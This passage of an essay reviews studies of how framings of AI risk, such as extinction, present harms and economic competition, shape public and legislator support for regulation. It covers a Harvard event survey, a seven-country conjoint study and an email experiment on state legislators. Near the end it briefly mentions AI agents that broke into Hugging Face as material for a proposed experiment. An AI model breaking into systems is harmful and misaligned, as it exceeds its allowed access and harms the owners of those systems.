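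Their strategy almost reverses the distraction hypothesis. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children so that governments introduce testing, independent audits and liability, which would later also help against catastrophes. They admit that this could fail if politicians stop at an easy measure, such as an age limit on chatbots. That seems quite likely, because a parent worried about her son's chatbot may be satisfied once he cannot open it, and she has no particular reason to demand tests for biological weapons risks.

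### An evening at Harvard

People who choose to hear the argument about extinction at length may respond differently. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

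*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median rose 20 points, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. The median is the middle answer in the group, so it jumped when that answer moved to a higher range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

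Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which could easily be chance.

The audience was unusual even before anyone had spoken. Its median answer was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. People who attend an evening event about a book with that title are probably easier to convince than most. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

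There was no comparison group either, so some people might have changed their answers after any hour spent thinking about AI. To control for this, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, randomly assigned each expert to read one of four texts, including an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

The Harvard result is consistent with the message test. A single sentence about extinction may do badly with a random American even though an hour's discussion persuades some of the people who choose to attend. No one knows how long the change lasted.

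### Safety or innovation

People's worries and the messages they like do not show which rules they want. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about rules directly (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on work, policing and war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to improve people's safety or promote technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because a computer combined these features at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

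A proposal's aim had the largest effect on participants' choices. They chose proposals for safety roughly 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. Where one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, participants must therefore have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

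The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Participants in China also favored safety, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). American participants did not prefer international rules to national ones, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

These results count against the claim by some politicians that voters want speed above all. But they measure preferences, not the effects of framing. Before each set of choices, everyone read a short text that gave about equal space to the benefits and risks of AI. To measure the effect of the competition framing, Lundgren and Tallberg would have had to tell half the participants that a rival country was about to overtake theirs and see whether the 12 points shrank. They might have shrunk a good deal, since the hypothetical proposals did not ask anyone to give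 up a job or a lead over China in exchange for safety.

In the survey, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This does not show that frightening people would increase support for safety rules, because the survey measured people's views of the risk without changing them. Some people may be cautious by temperament, and so both worry about AI and support safety rules.

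Participants' position on the left or right made no difference to the rules they preferred. The results were more complicated in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers about AI and EU rules. Support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought the existing rules went far enough. But ideology and emotion seemed to matter more among people who regarded AI mainly as a risk, while those who saw it as an opportunity paid more attention to the policy's content. If so, the same message could affect the two groups differently.

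### Emails to legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test framings on lawmakers, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and it stressed either technological competition or ethics (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

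One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended an online seminar for legislators that December.

Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 offices in 1,000 had engaged with the background email, about 134 would have engaged with a story. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition. Schiff and Schiff's own summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this was true whichever party the legislator belonged to.

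That result is evidence that American politicians are interested in more than the race with China. It also fits poorly with the finding that the public has no special influence on attention to ethics in Washington, although a legislator may open an email about a wrongful arrest without having heard about the subject from voters. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any law on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. Campaigners may therefore find it hardest to reach the part-time legislatures that have the least help in understanding AI.

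Opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and a staff member may have opened it. Schiff and Schiff sent no message about extinction, so their experiment can't show whether one would have drawn attention away from the arrest. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had a position on AI to defend, so the parties may respond less alike now. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, writes that early American policy on AI looked bipartisan but later developments have raised doubts about whether it will stay so.

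### Framings without a test

Most of these studies compared existential risk, present harms and economic competition. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) instead examined how people interpret claims that AI helps or harms the environment. None of the experiments above tested the cultural or the wisdom framing.

The three messages about mental health that Trippenbach and colleagues tested come closest to the cognitive framing. One of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did badly enough to pull down the average for the theme. People chose the other two as best about as often as worst. But people who dislike a message about a therapist may still care whether their children learn to write, so we can infer little from these results about how the public would respond to evidence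 on lost skills.

A proper test of the cognitive framing would be easy to run. One group could read about pupils who did worse in exams after practising with a chatbot, another about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a third about something unrelated. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget among alignment research, inspectors and schools, and again a month later. The fixed budget would show whether concern for one danger takes money from another, which ratings cannot show. The second round would show whether the effect lasts.

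The cultural framing would be harder to test, because a short text about one writer may not convey a loss of variety. The wisdom framing would also be hard to test, because telling participants that people lack the judgement to use AI well is close to asking them to favour delay. A researcher who then found more support for delay might have measured only whether participants had understood the text.
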